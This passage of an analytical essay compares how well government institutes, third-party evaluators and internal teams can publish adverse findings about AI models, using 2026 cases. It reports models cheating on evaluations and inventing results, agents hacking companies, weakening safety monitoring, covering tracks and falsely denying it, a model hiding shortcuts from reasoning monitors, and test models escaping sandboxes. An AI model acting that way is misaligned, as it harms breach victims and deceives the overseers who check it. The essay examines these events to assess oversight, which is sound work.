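METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish, but its report came out on 26 June, 13 days before OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). OpenAI had no obvious reason to hide the cheating METR found, since the system card also acknowledged cheating and invented research results, according to R&D World. The finding was more awkward for METR, which had to admit that its best-known measure had broken down. In July UK AISI reported cheating in all of its hacking evaluations, so the problem was not limited to METR's tasks.

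OpenAI released the model anyway. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had detected the misconduct, but warned that it might worry more about a future model that showed less misconduct, because that model might have learned to avoid detection.

### Apollo's complaint about OpenAI

Apollo Research's latest adverse finding concerns a developer's conduct. Within three weeks of Apollo announcing its pilot at OpenAI, Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said publicly that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope as "one part of one model's training".

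Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, called this a mischaracterisation of the "initial access" the company intended to give. He also objected to what he saw as an attempt to influence the decision while talks continued (Faisal 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*).

OpenAI had divided the assessment into two stages, so the "initial" one could reasonably be narrower. But in the announcement that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI promised that the first stage would include access to monitoring systems and the behaviour they had flagged. If Meinke's description is accurate, Apollo was getting less access than OpenAI had announced.

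Apollo risked a lot by complaining, including the rest of the pilot and any later invitation, so its complaint is some of the best evidence that an outside evaluator is willing to speak up. Chen could be right that the complaint was also a negotiating tactic, but it could still be true. As of early December, the two sides were still talking and OpenAI had not announced any change to Apollo's access.

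### What developers have disclosed about themselves

An internal finding can have larger consequences than anything an outsider reports. In late September 2026, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October, over safety concerns that researchers had raised, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *OpenAI Canceled a Model That Didn't Quite Meet Its Own Bar* (2026), a machine-written digest of press coverage. Smith's *OpenAI Pulls New AI Model Over Safety Concerns, but There's a Catch* (2026) also attributes the decision to safety. Abandoning a model so close to release is expensive, so the cancellation is good evidence that researchers' objections can stop a launch, though it does not show how often executives overrule them.

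OpenAI has been slower to disclose its agents' misbehaviour than UK AISI, which took a week to publish its own incident. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported that over the summer OpenAI's agents hacked into companies, communicated with one another without permission and tried to cover their tracks. Fortune reported that by 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases, most from May or June. In one case, an agent breached an Australian health data portal in June, and the Australian government did not hear of it until September. OpenAI may have spent some of the delay finding the cases, but the victims of a breach need to know before the investigation is complete.

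On 20 October OpenAI described two more cases, in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI admitted that it had no satisfying explanation. A company that wanted only to reassure people would have been less candid, although the admission came after months of public pressure.

In October 2026 Google disclosed a training mistake that an outsider would have struggled to find. It had meant to penalise a model for taking shortcuts, but accidentally applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning as well. The model then discussed its shortcuts openly 61% less often, and the share of its shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning alone would have overestimated its improvement.

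Google's result supports METR's warning that a model with fewer visible faults may be harder to trust. Google cited the result to explain why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning. The disclosure was useful to other developers but carried little risk for Google, because it concerned a mistake in one training run and supported the company's existing policy.

Anthropic's search for its own incidents shows how an outside check can improve an internal one. Its models had reached the open internet in hacking tests that were supposed to be sealed off. The company's first search covered 141,006 test runs and missed a fourth incident, which came to light in August while staff were preparing material for METR, according to noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. According to the company, a first scan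 flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found nothing else as serious, though Claude is not an ideal judge of its own developer's models.

### The three kinds of evaluator compared

The table rates how well each arrangement would protect an adverse finding about a developer's model from anyone who wanted to suppress it, whether a developer or a minister. The ratings are judgements, and individual organisations differ.

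| Arrangement | Government institutes | Third-party evaluators | Internal teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | **Partial.** Developers do not choose the head, but governments that court them do | **Strong.** They choose their own leaders, though OpenAI must approve some embedded staff | **Weak.** The developer chooses |
| Funding | **Partial.** Public money, which the parent government can cut or redirect | **Partial.** Some refuse developers' fees, but they rely on a few donors and on free access | **Weak.** The developer controls budget and computing power |
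| Staffing | **Partial.** Many recruits come from developers and could return for higher pay, but public conflict-of-interest rules apply | **Partial.** They recruit from the same small pool and write most of their own rules | **Weak.** Pay and careers depend on the developer |
| Removal | **Weak.** Heads have no protected term, and CAISI's chosen director lasted four days | **Partial.** A developer cannot dismiss them but can decline to invite them back | **Weak.** The developer can dismiss staff, as OpenAI did with three safety staff in a disputed case |
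| Housing | **Partial.** Outside developers, but usually inside departments that promote AI | **Strong.** Separate organisations, though embedded staff work on the developer's premises | **Weak.** Inside the developer |
| Access | **Partial.** Mostly voluntary, though the EU AI Office has legal powers | **Weak.** The developer sets the limits, as Apollo's dispute shows | **Strong.** They can test throughout training and see internal records |
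| Publication | **Partial.** UK AISI publishes often, but the White House paused CAISI's reports | **Partial.** Newer agreements protect conclusions, but developers can redact evidence | **Weak.** The developer decides what to publish and when |

Adding up the ratings would be misleading, because one weak arrangement can stop a finding. The ratings also predict behaviour poorly, since UK AISI and CAISI have similar ratings but very different publication records. Neither has a protected head, a legal right to models or a duty to publish, yet AISI named American models and disclosed its own accident, while CAISI had to pause its reports. Much of the difference probably comes from what their governments wanted at the time. A new British minister could make AISI more like CAISI without changing any law.

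### Findings that stay hidden

These cases cannot show how often evaluators suppress bad results, because all of them became public. The public record could look the same whether evaluators had found 12 serious problems and hidden one, or found 50 and hidden 39. CAISI's count of more than 40 evaluations shows that most of its work is unpublished, but not how many of those evaluations found a problem.

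The cases are also few and recent, and most involve Anthropic or OpenAI. Those two companies disclose more than some of their competitors, so a developer that appears in none of them may have safer models or just publish less. The same few evaluators appear repeatedly, so a change in one evaluator's leadership or contract could alter the pattern.

Most of the findings also helped the organisation that published them, at least slightly. Anthropic's warning about Mythos advertised the model's power, and CAISI's reports on DeepSeek helped American companies compete. Apollo also offers a monitoring product, so it gains if people worry about what AI agents do unobserved. These benefits don't make the findings false, and other evaluators confirmed some of them. But the strongest evidence about independence comes from cases where publishing went against the evaluator's own interests, such as AISI's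 account of its failed controls, METR's admission that its measure no longer worked, and Apollo's complaint about a company it was still working with.
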